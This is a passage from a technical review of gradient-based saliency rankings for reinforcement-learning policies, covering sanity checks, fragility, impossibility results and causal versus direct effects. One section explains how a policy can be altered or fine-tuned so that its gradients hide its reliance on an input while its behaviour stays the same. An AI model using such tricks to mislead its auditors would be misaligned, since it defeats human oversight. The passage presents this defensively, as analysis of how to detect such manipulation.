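| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | up to 240,000 | 21% | 0.8 |
| Step of 10% of the range | 8,000 | 11% | at most 0.13 |
| Fresh random value | 8,000 | 4% | 0.0006 (ratio of variances) |

The size of the step should come from the application, such as a typical sensor error or the usual change in a reading over a minute. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) measured how simulated robot arms trained to imitate people respond to the reported position of an object. Malili moved the reported position by 5 mm in each direction, slightly less than the smallest noise level in the main experiments, 6 mm. One of the two kinds of policy generates its actions from random noise, so Malili used the same random noise for both positions so that it would not affect the measured difference.

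Malili left out states where the action exceeded 80% of its normalised limit, because clipping flattens the measured response. That was reasonable for comparing the sensitivity of two policies. For a ranking, the same rule would remove emergency braking and every other situation where the action is near its limit, so it is better to keep those states and use a larger step.

Kucherenko and Iooss warn that large steps cannot properly account for effects much narrower than the step. If a policy opens a relief valve only while the pressure is between 7.9 and 8.0 bar, a step of 1 bar will usually jump over that range. Trying two or three step sizes guards against this.

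Once the slopes and the actual changes in the action have been computed, comparing them takes little extra work. At each state, the analyst multiplies the slope by the step in the feature and compares the result with the actual change in the action. If the two agree almost everywhere, the slopes predict the effect of steps of that size well. If they disagree, the states with the largest discrepancies are likely to lie near a threshold or on a ripple, and the analyst can find out which by sweeping the feature through its range at a few of those states.

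## Whether gradients reflect what the policy has learned

A ranking that reflects what a policy has learned should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. If it stays the same, it must come from something else, such as the network's layout or the scale of its inputs. Several popular methods for explaining image classifiers appeared to fail this test. The plain gradient passes, but passing is only a minimum requirement, and two policies that behave almost identically can still have very different gradients.

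### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original. They did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and also tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits and clothing. In a second version, they randomised one layer and left the others intact.

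Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the maps made from plain gradients and those from Grad-CAM. Maps from two other methods hardly changed, even when every weight was random. These were guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a trained model, so a viewer could mistake the outline of a bird for the reason a network classified the image as a bird.

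The signed scores from integrated gradients and from the product of gradient and input lost all rank correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute scores stayed similar and the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so in a picture of a digit on a black background, where black is zero, the product is zero at every black pixel whatever the gradient is.

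A ranking of named features can have the same problem. Suppose a network receives raw pressure and flow readings, with standard deviations of 0.1 bar and 50 units. Before training, the random weights give the output a similar slope for both inputs, so when the analyst multiplies each slope by the input's standard deviation, flow typically ranks first by a factor of several hundred. If the trained network gives the same order, the ranking may still describe its sensitivity correctly, but the order is not evidence of anything the network learned.

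Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Gradient maps from these networks differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, although the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

The gradient unsurprisingly passes this test. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so changing the weights changes the gradient. Passing shows that a method depends on the network, but not that a person can draw correct conclusions from its output.

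### Disputes over the test

Later work questioned whether the test can rank methods, or even fail them fairly. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that it gives noisy maps good scores. They proved that statistically unrelated maps score close to the best possible when the test uses the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore do extremely well. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with the weights.

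Binder and colleagues also showed that a correct explanation should sometimes stay much the same after the scrambling. They write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ the scrambled upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on an input, the output can't either, whatever $g$ is. For example, if a policy's first layer gives a broken sensor a weight of zero, the sensor's saliency is correctly zero both before and after the later layers are randomised. In ResNet-34, an image classifier whose shortcut connections carry signals around each group of layers, randomising a layer left the class scores correlated with the original ones, so a correct map should not change much there either.

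The test's results also differed from those of a more direct test, in which Binder and colleagues replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy and compared the change in output with the saliency scores. In the second test, guided backpropagation clearly did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

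Third, the result depends on the task. A photograph usually has one object in the middle, so a trained network and a random one may both respond most to that object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks where the right answer was known and an untrained network should not find it. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, and only the one from a certain group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant photograph in the trained network and both photographs in a random one, so guided backpropagation passed the test it had failed earlier.

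Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise no longer counts as sensitivity to the weights. Gradient methods lost the most from this change. The other drops the comparison of maps altogether and measures how much more disordered a map becomes when the whole network is random. If $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, $e$ the original map and $\hat e$ the map from the random network, the result is

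$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The original test and the repaired version ranked ten methods very differently, with the repaired version placing guided backpropagation above the gradient methods. The outputs of all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights were random, so all ten pass if the test is a simple yes or no. Even the repaired version was not fully reliable, since in some settings it ranked randomly drawn scores slightly above real methods such as Grad-CAM.

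The test is still useful for detecting a ranking that does not depend on training at all, but it does not show that gradients are better than other methods that pass.

### Shifting the inputs

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* varies the network and keeps the input fixed. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* describes the reverse, a change to the input that the network exactly cancels. The researchers trained a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 units, which reached 98.3% accuracy. They then added a constant vector $m$ to every image and corrected the first layer's constants to compensate:

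$$w^\top (x+m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b .$$

Every unit then has the same activity as before, so the plain gradient stayed the same in their comparison. The product of the gradient and the input changed because the shift adds $m$ to the input used in the score. By choosing $m$, the researchers could make a picture such as a checkerboard appear in the explanation of a digit. The results for integrated gradients depended on the baseline. When every pixel was lowered by 1, the maps stayed the same with a baseline set to the darkest value in the data, which moved with the pixels, but changed with a baseline fixed at zero. With the checkerboard shift, the maps changed for both baselines.

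The same thing happens to the room heater if its thermometers report kelvin instead of degrees Celsius. The slopes keep their absolute values of 0.5 for indoor temperature and 0.1 for outdoor temperature. On the cold evening, with 19 degrees indoors and 5 outdoors, the products of slope and reading are 9.5 and 0.5 in Celsius but about 146 and 28 in kelvin. The indoor product is therefore 19 times the outdoor product in Celsius, but only about 5 times in kelvin.

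Two networks with different weights but identical predictions for every input have the same plain gradient, because identical functions have identical derivatives. The paper suggests that their gradients could differ, but its point applies to guided backpropagation, which depends on how the network computes its output. Two policies that agree only on the states they visit, or only to within a small error, can still have quite different plain gradients.

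### Small changes to a single state

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter its saliency map but not its label. They used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly, and capped the change to each pixel value. Over 300 small steps, the search either lowered the scores of the pixels that had been most salient or moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Both versions produced images that looked unchanged to a person but had very different saliency maps. In one example, the most salient area moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the label remained "trailer truck".

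Even random changes to an image can greatly alter its saliency map. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved each pixel value up or down at random by 8 units, the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. This was true of plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's activity with a reference. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that turned the images' saliency maps into almost any chosen picture.

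To explain the effect, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient after a small shift $\delta$ as $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Their simplest example is a model $S = g(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum passed through a curve $g$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, each slope changes by the fraction

$$\epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)},$$

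where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For equal weights whose squares add up to 1, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs. It is 3 for a policy with nine inputs and nearly 400 for a colour photograph with 150,000, so policies with a short list of features should be much less exposed. In line with this, the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection proved harder to attack than full-sized photographs.

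In this example, every slope changes by the same factor, so the slopes can change a lot but their order stays the same. For the order to change, different parts of the network have to determine the output. This happens in a robot that slows down according to the smaller of two distance readings. At readings of 1.00 and 1.01 m, the first sensor has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0, but if the first reading is 0.02 m too high, the slopes are reversed.

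Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient is correct in both cases, since it measures the network's local sensitivity at two different inputs. The network itself varies quickly between them. An average over many states is more stable than a single map because such reversals largely even out. Using a gradient to explain one decision, such as why a controller braked at a particular moment, is riskier.

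### Networks altered to show chosen gradients

A designer can also change the ranking by altering the network instead of the inputs. Adding the earlier ripple, $0.01\sin(1000x)$, to a policy's action can put $x$ at the top of the ranking, although it changes the action by at most 0.01. The designer can lower a feature's rank by rounding the feature to the nearest 0.01 before the policy uses it. The slope is then zero everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values, which a sample of states will almost certainly miss. If the original slope was never more than 1, the action changes by at most 0.005.

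Fine-tuning can achieve similar results without such visible additions. The designer trains a copy $\pi_\theta$ of the original policy $\pi$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-\pi(s)\bigr\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \nabla_s \pi_\theta(s)-t(s)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps the behaviour the same, the second pulls the gradients towards a chosen target $t(s)$, and $\lambda$ sets their balance. Image classifiers altered in this general way keep nearly all their accuracy, but their explanations change greatly.

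A company could use this method to hide a policy's reliance on some input, but misleading rankings can also arise unintentionally. Most training methods reward a policy for its actions and don't directly constrain its slopes, so two training runs can produce policies that act alike but have different saliency rankings. Changing each feature by a realistic amount protects against both of the tricks above. A step of a tenth of the range changes the ripple's contribution by at most 0.02, and it changes a rounded feature almost as much as the unrounded one.

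### Impossibility theorems

Some attribution methods can fail to reveal what a model does even when nobody has tampered with it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that when a policy adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score comes from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

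A small example contains the main idea. Compare two policies,

$$a_1 = x + y, \qquad a_2 = 4x - 3x^2 + y,$$

at the state $x = 1$, $y = 1$, with a baseline of zero for both features. In each policy, the part that depends on $x$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current state, so a complete and linear method gives $x$ a score of 1 in both. If $x$ now increases from 1 to 1.1, however, the first action rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.23.

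Suppose that an analyst sees only the scores and has to say whether increasing $x$ will raise the action. The scores are the same for both policies, so any rule answers "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is right with probability $p$ for the first policy and $1-p$ for the second, which on average is no better than tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any complete and linear method and any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks. They extend the result to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and to finding a change in the input that would produce a desired output.

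This worst-case result shows that the scores alone cannot guarantee a correct answer, but they may still be right in most cases. An analyst who also knows that the policy is close to linear can rule out the second policy above.

The methods covered do not include a plain averaged gradient, because slopes do not add up to a difference in output. In the example, the slopes for $x$ are 1 and −2, so the gradient at that state distinguishes the two policies. But the usual ranking averages the absolute values of the gradients, which removes their signs. The policies $a = x$ and $a = -x$ therefore get identical scores, and the ranking cannot be used to tell whether increasing $x$ will raise the action.

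To predict the effect of a larger step $h$ from a signed gradient, the analyst needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. If that rate is never more than $L$, then

$$\left|\pi(x+h)-\pi(x)-h\,\pi'(x)\right| \le \tfrac12 L h^2 .$$

For $L = 2$ and a step of 0.1, the prediction is off by at most 0.01. For a policy with sharp thresholds, $L$ is so large that this limit on the error is too loose to be useful. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than more complex attribution methods.

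### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Most of these tests used photographs, and there is less evidence on policies. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, applied several gradient methods from image classification to game-playing agents. They argued that the maps can reveal when an agent has memorised a sequence of moves instead of learning to respond to the game. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*, cite the same work for the view that gradient maps of policies are generally poor. Both views can be true, because a map can be too noisy to explain a single move and still show that an agent ignores most of the screen.

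In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) ran the weight-scrambling test on Q-learning agents in four Atari games. They compared five perturbation methods, so their results do not cover the plain gradient. The noise-based method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the weights of the output layer. It adds up the changes in all the outputs, and a random output layer may roughly preserve the size of the change in the layer below. Measuring only the change in one specific action's output fixed the problem. A method that alters the input therefore does not necessarily reflect everything the network has learned.

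Noisy gradients may also accurately reflect a policy that responds to patterns people cannot see. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, studied what she calls high-sensitivity directions. A small shift of the input along such a direction $v$ greatly reduces the agent's return, while a shift of the same size in a random direction has almost no effect. Korkmaz computed a direction from a single state and applied it to every state in a different episode. The directions correlated strongly across states and, in several cases, across different Atari games. Policies trained to resist such shifts shared these directions with ordinary policies.

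A linear example from the same paper suggests why one direction can work in many states. Suppose the agent scores each action $a$ by a weighted sum $w_a^\top s$ and takes the highest. Moving the input along $w_b$ then favours action $b$ in every state, which hurts performance if $b$ is often a bad action. Korkmaz takes the correlations as evidence that the games themselves contain features that are useful for choosing actions but extremely sensitive to small changes.

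A ranking of single inputs can miss a direction of this kind. Suppose an action output depends on 10,000 pixels, with a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 for each. No pixel stands out, and moving one of them by 0.01 changes the output by 0.0001. Moving all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the output, changes it by 1. If the direction of each move is random, the output typically changes by only 0.01.

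In the most systematic recent study, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms and scored the saliency of objects on the screen at intervals during training. They used the same game states each time, so any change in the scores had to come from the weights. They mostly computed saliency with LRP, but their main results also held with plain gradients.

In the game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later, the bricks accounted for about 60% of saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two forms of Q-learning, but about 20% in agents trained with PPO and A2C, which train the policy directly. Changing the colour of the bricks almost completely ruined the performance of the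 DQN and QR-DQN agents but barely affected the PPO and A2C agents. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on either group.

In all four games that Beylier and colleagues studied, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar saliency profiles than agents trained with different algorithms. This is good evidence that saliency summed over whole objects can be stable across training runs. It doesn't show that the order of individual inputs is equally stable, because summing over an object hides any differences between agents in the saliency of its parts.

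In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained simulated people to press one of four buttons, which were either fixed or shifted at random by 10 cm. The agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons, which fits the idea that the others relied on remembered positions. But this result is harder to interpret because the agents with fixed buttons had mastered their task, with an average score of 76, while those with moving buttons largely had not, with an average of about −5.

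### Retraining a policy to have cleaner gradients

One response to noisy gradients is to train a policy whose gradients are easier to read. Xing and colleagues do this with a method called DIGR (Distillation with selective Input Gradient Regularization). They start with a trained policy $\pi_t$ and compute perturbation maps for a sample of its states. They then train a new policy $\pi_\theta$, starting from random weights, to minimise

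$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{i\,:\,M^{p}_i\le\lambda} M^{g}_i\right] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_t(s)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(s)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $M^p_i$ is the old policy's perturbation saliency for input $i$, $M^g_i$ is the new policy's gradient saliency, and both run from 0 to 1. The first term penalises gradients on inputs whose perturbation saliency is below a threshold $\lambda$, which Xing and colleagues set to 0.1. The second term, known as policy distillation, trains the new policy to choose actions with the same probabilities as the old one.

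The aim is to compute maps faster. In a driving simulator that delivers a camera image every 0.05 seconds, a perturbation map took 0.97 seconds to compute and a gradient map took 0.002 seconds. The retrained policies performed about as well as the originals in all three tasks that Xing and colleagues tried. They also measured the quality of the maps on 10,000 states from their grid world, counting the agent and the object it must fetch as important and the empty squares as unimportant. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen important location scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one.

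| Map | Saliency on agent and object | Saliency on empty squares | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original policy | 56 | 278 | 0.840 |
| Guided backpropagation, original policy | 83 | 36 | 0.993 |
| Blur perturbation, original policy | 86 | 78 | 0.989 |
| Gradient, retrained policy | 73 | 0 | 0.997 |

These numbers measure how well a map matches what a person expects. Guided backpropagation scores very well on them, although it failed the original weight-scrambling test. An empty square can also matter to a policy, since an obstacle appearing there might change the route. The original policy's gradients on empty squares may therefore accurately describe an untidy network.

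The retrained policy is a different network that resembles the original in its choice of actions, so it does not explain the original. Its training objective has the same form as the one for faking gradients, with one term to preserve behaviour and another to shape the explanation. Xing and colleagues' results show that the two policies differ in their sensitivity to small input changes, which is what gradient saliency measures. The retrained policies were much more robust to four kinds of attack that make such changes, and most of the gain came from the gradient penalty, not from distillation.

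This objection disappears if the operator replaces the original policy with the retrained one, because the gradients then describe the network that is making the decisions. The gain in robustness is then evidence that the penalty changed the policy's responses as well as its maps. But the analyst still has to check whether the policy relies on features that the penalty removed from the maps. When Xing and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 in Breakout, the paddle faded from the gradient maps, although it is hard to see how a policy could play the game without tracking the paddle. Moving the paddle in the input and recording the retrained policy's actions would show whether the policy still tracks it.

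### Checking the stability of a ranking

An analyst can test a ranking of a few named inputs in four ways without changing the environment's rules. Each test isolates a different source of variation.

The check that takes the least computation is to resample whole runs, as described earlier, perhaps 1,000 times. If pressure ranks above the forecast in all 1,000 resamples, the sample of states is large enough to separate them. If the forecast ranks above a compressor's level in only 620, the analyst should report a tie. Adding realistic sensor noise to the states before recomputing the gradients also shows whether the order depends on tiny differences in the readings.

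Comparing the trained policy's ranking with those from random networks of the same design shows how much of the ranking comes from training. All the layers should be random, to avoid the problem Binder and colleagues found with intact lower layers, and the states and input scaling should stay the same. One random network is not enough, because with nine inputs the rank correlation between two unrelated orders has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so a correlation of 0.5 can easily arise by chance. A hundred random networks give a range for each feature's rank. A feature that ranks first in the trained policy and in most of the random networks probably does so because of scaling.

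Retraining the policy from several random seeds shows whether the ranking depends on the task or on the particular network. If nine inputs were ranked at random, five policies would all put the same input first about once in 6,600 tries. Such agreement is strong evidence against chance, but the random networks are still needed to rule out input scaling as the cause. Rankings that disagree can each be correct for their own policy. When two sensors carry the same information, for example, one policy may learn to use the first and another the second. In that case, the analyst should avoid statements such as "this task depends on the first sensor" and should recompute the ranking whenever the operator retrains the policy.

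Rankings can be compared across checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, without any extra training. The analyst computes the ranking for each copy on the same set of states, as Beylier and colleagues did, so that only the weights differ. The ranking normally changes a lot early on because the policy is still learning. The most informative copies come from the end of training, when the return has stopped improving. If two inputs keep swapping places at that stage, the policy can perform equally well with either order, and the final copy's ranking depends partly on when training stopped.

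## Inputs that move together or cause one another

Take a controller that reads two thermometers in the same tank and computes

$$a = 10x_1 - 10x_2 .$$

Both slopes have an absolute value of 10, so a gradient ranking puts both thermometers near the top. But the two readings are nearly always almost the same, so the two terms nearly cancel and the action barely moves. Suppose the tank's temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree and each thermometer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees. The action then has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Another input with a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would move the action about seven times as far as the two thermometers together, yet it would rank last because its gradient is a tenth the size of theirs.

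Rescaling the inputs doesn't help, because both thermometers vary by a full degree. The trouble is that a partial derivative measures the effect of changing $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays fixed, which hardly ever happens in this tank. For a linear policy with slopes $g_j$, the variance of the action is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \sum_j g_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s_j) + \sum_{j\neq k} g_j g_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_j,s_k).$$

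A saliency ranking uses only the information in the first sum. For the thermometers, the first sum is about 200 and the second is about −200, and together they add up to 0.02.

The slopes of 10 are still correct, and they matter when a sensor is faulty. If one thermometer drifts by half a degree, the action changes by 5, which is 35 times its usual standard deviation. The ranking is therefore useful for judging the effect of sensor faults in this controller, but it is a poor guide to what drives the controller in normal operation.

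Training barely constrains such slopes. Adding $c\,(x_1 - x_2)$ to a policy changes its action by only about $0.014c$ in visited states, so policies with quite different values of $c$ earn nearly the same return. The fixed no-fly zone in the air traffic study by Mehmeti and colleagues is an extreme case of this problem.

### Copies of one feature

Suppose a policy has a slope of 1 for pressure and 0.6 for flow, with both inputs on the same scale, so pressure ranks first. Now suppose the policy receives the same pressure reading through two inputs. Any two slopes that add up to 1 produce the same behaviour. If training gives each copy a slope of 0.5, flow ranks first, although the policy responds to pressure exactly as before. Many training methods penalise the sum of squared weights, which favours this equal split in a linear policy because it makes the sum smallest. With slopes of 3 and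 −2, which also add up to 1, both copies rank above flow.

For exact copies, the analyst can add the signed slopes before taking the absolute value, as with stacked observations of one feature. This gives 1 in every case. For inputs that nearly agree, the sum measures the policy's response when they move together. The separate slopes are still worth reporting because they show how the policy responds when the inputs disagree.

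Many state descriptions repeat information in forms that are harder to spot than exact copies. A robot's joint angles determine where its gripper is, and on a road of known length, the distance from the start determines the distance to the end. When one feature causes or determines another, it is unclear whether a change in the first should include the resulting change in the second.

### Direct and total effects

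The direct effect of a feature is its effect on the action with the other features held fixed. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in the other features. If $s_1$ influences $s_2$, the total effect of a small change is

$$\frac{da}{ds_1} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_1} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_2}\,\frac{ds_2}{ds_1}.$$

Gradient saliency measures only an input's direct effect on the policy's output, not its effect through other inputs. In the room heater example, a one-degree drop outdoors directly adds 0.1 kW, and a one-degree drop indoors adds 0.5 kW. If the outdoor drop also cools the room by 0.4 degrees, its total effect is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 kW. In a badly insulated house where the room cools by 0.9 degrees, the total effect is 0.55 kW and outdoor temperature ranks first by total effect, even though the controller hasn't changed.

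In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues estimate total effects in five steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.
2. Use recorded runs to fit a function that predicts each variable from its direct causes.
3. At the state of interest, subtract each prediction from the actual value. The remainder stands for everything the model leaves out, such as luck or unmeasured conditions.
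4. Change one feature by a small amount $\delta$ and recompute everything it affects, including the action, while keeping the remainders fixed.
5. Divide the absolute change in the action by $\delta$.

Their importance score for feature $i$ is therefore

$$w_i = \frac{\bigl|A_{\,s_i+\delta} - a\bigr|}{\delta},$$

where $a$ is the actual action and $A_{\,s_i+\delta}$ is the action the policy would have taken if feature $i$ had been higher by $\delta$. They average the scores for a positive and a negative $\delta$. The corresponding saliency score is the same except that every other input keeps its recorded value.

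They compare the two scores on a small example with three inputs and one outside variable $v$:

$$s_2 = 2s_1 + u_2, \qquad s_3 = -v + u_3, \qquad a = s_1 - 2s_2^2 + 3s_3 + u_a .$$

The $u$ terms are the remainders. In the paper's example state, $s_1$ is 0.5 and $s_2$ is 0.86. The table shows the effects of a very small change, which follow from the paper's formulas and constants.

| Variable | Direct effect | Total effect |
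|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | −5.88 |
| $s_2$ | −3.44 | −3.44 |
| $s_3$ | 3 | 3 |
| $v$ | none, because it is not an input | −3 |

$s_1$ ranks last of the three inputs by direct effect but first by total effect, which has the opposite sign. Its effect through $s_2$ is nearly seven times as strong as its direct effect.

### Crops, cars and a lunar lander

A variable can have a total effect on a policy's action even if the policy never receives it. In an irrigation problem, Wang and colleagues use a policy that sets the amount of water from humidity, crop weight and solar radiation. Rain is not an input, so a saliency ranking leaves it out, but it affects irrigation by raising humidity. According to their equations, 0.1 more rain raises humidity by 0.07, which lowers irrigation by about 0.04 from its original 0.67.

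The paper also reports a higher score for humidity than saliency gives, and attributes the difference to humidity's indirect effect on irrigation through crop weight. But under the paper's own growth equation, this indirect effect is small. At the state analysed, raising humidity by 0.1 directly lowers irrigation by 0.06. It also changes crop weight by less than 0.003 for any irrigation level between 0 and 1.5, which changes the policy's output by about 0.003 at most. A much larger increase in the score would have to come from errors in the small neural network trained to imitate the crop.

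The clearest case is a car that must reach a goal as fast as possible and stop there. Its state consists of its velocity, its position (the distance from the start) and its distance to the goal. The policy accelerates fully until the distance to the goal falls to a fixed threshold, then brakes fully. (The printed formula has the two cases reversed.) Position does not appear in the rule, so it has zero saliency. But moving the car forward shortens the distance to the goal. When this effect is counted, position and distance to the goal get identical scores, which peak at 0.502 around the moment the car starts to brake.

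Position scores as high as distance to the goal, even though position has zero saliency. The number 0.502 has no physical meaning, because the action takes only two values and the score is a jump of fixed size divided by $\delta$. When Wang and colleagues increased $\delta$, the peak fell and more time steps had a score above zero. They warn that scores computed with different values of $\delta$ can't be compared.

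The two approaches often agree. In a simulated moon landing with eight inputs, their scores differed only for the lander's two position coordinates and its angle. These affect whether the legs touch the ground, and leg contact is itself an input. The other inputs have no such indirect path to the action in the causal graph, so their direct and total effects are equal.

Wang and colleagues also link copies of the model over successive time steps, so that a change at one step carries over to later ones. In a game of blackjack, they measured how much earlier decisions affected the fifth and final decision. Recent decisions had more effect than early ones. Changing the player's hand by one point had about the same effect whenever it happened, because the extra point usually stays in the total.

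### What the causal method assumes

The method needs a correct causal graph. If the analyst reversed the arrow between the car's position and its distance to the goal, position would score zero again. Wang and colleagues suggest using background knowledge or an algorithm that infers the graph from data. However, Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that causal structure generally can't be recovered from observations alone. A hidden common cause is a particular danger because it can make two features rise and fall together even though neither affects the other.

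The method also assumes that the unexplained part of each variable is added to the prediction. Suppose the true relation is $s_2 = u\,s_1$, with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 3$ at the current state, so $u = 3$. Doubling $s_1$ would raise $s_2$ to 6. If the fitted model is $s_2 = 2s_1 + u$, the unexplained part $u$ is 1 and the model predicts 5. Wang and colleagues say more flexible models can replace this assumption. They also acknowledge that an inaccurate model biases the scores, and that the method may work poorly on images, where many inputs interact in complex ways.

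None of this is necessary for a direct effect. The analyst has the network and can compute its response to any input exactly.

### Which effect an explanation should report

Wang and colleagues argue for total effects because people usually understand explanations in causal terms, and because changing one feature alone can create an impossible state. On a road 350 m long, a car can't be 100 m from the start and 300 m from the end. The policy's response to such a state may be a poor guide to how it behaves on the road.

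Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for measuring direct effects. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers an algorithm receives as inputs. These inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the world. Changing one input while holding the others fixed is therefore an intervention on the network, and it requires no causal graph of the world.

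Both arguments are sound because they concern different changes. If the sensor that measures the distance to the goal fails, the distance input changes but the car's position does not, and the direct effect gives the immediate change in the action. If the car is 10 m further along, both inputs change, and the total effect is the right measure. An engineer who wants to know whether the policy needs its position input should use the direct effect, since setting that input to any value leaves the action unchanged. From the total effect, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the policy depends on it.

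If the software calculates the distance to the goal from the position reading, a faulty position sensor corrupts both inputs. The engineer then needs a causal graph of the sensors and software, which may differ from the causal graph of the road.

The direct effect is the better default for a ranking meant to describe the network, because a total effect also depends on the policy's surroundings, as the two houses with the same heater show. But the objection about impossible states applies even to the tiny changes that gradients measure. The thermometers' slopes of 10 describe a direction in which the data hardly vary, and training barely constrains the slopes in such directions.

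### Missing features in Shapley methods

In Shapley attribution, the choice between direct and total effects returns in the choice of what replaces the missing features. Let $C$ be the set of known features and $\bar C$ the others. One option is to copy the missing values from a randomly chosen visited state, whatever the known features are:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(s_C, S_{\bar C})\bigr].$$

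This is independent replacement, also called marginal replacement. Conditional replacement averages the policy's output over only those visited states that match the known features:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S)\mid S_C = s_C\bigr].$$

In the thermometer example, the scores depend heavily on the choice between independent and conditional replacement. If the thermometers read 1.01 and 1.00 degrees above average, the action is 0.1. Independent replacement gives them scores of 10.1 and −10, similar to the slopes. Conditional replacement gives each a score of about 0.05, because one reading nearly determines the other and the action is almost always close to zero.

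Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement using the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, where the two inputs are always both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, conditional replacement gives each input a score of 0.25, although the output doesn't depend on $x_2$. Independent replacement gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. They regard a non-zero score for an unused input as a flaw.

They also ran numerical tests on linear models with known coefficients, and independent replacement had smaller errors. But they defined the correct score as the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is exactly what independent replacement gives for a linear model. The tests therefore confirm that the calculation is correct, but they don't show that this is the right definition of importance.

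Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional replacement in their 2025 framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). They prove that, among all policies that receive only the features in $C$, the conditional average has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities. They also argue that a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. They think the guarantee of a zero score for unused inputs matters little in practice, because a neural network usually uses every input at least a little.

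If a policy makes very little use of an input, replacing that input independently of the others normally gives it a score near zero, which is useful to know. Replacing it conditionally on the others can give it a large score just because it is correlated with something the policy does use.

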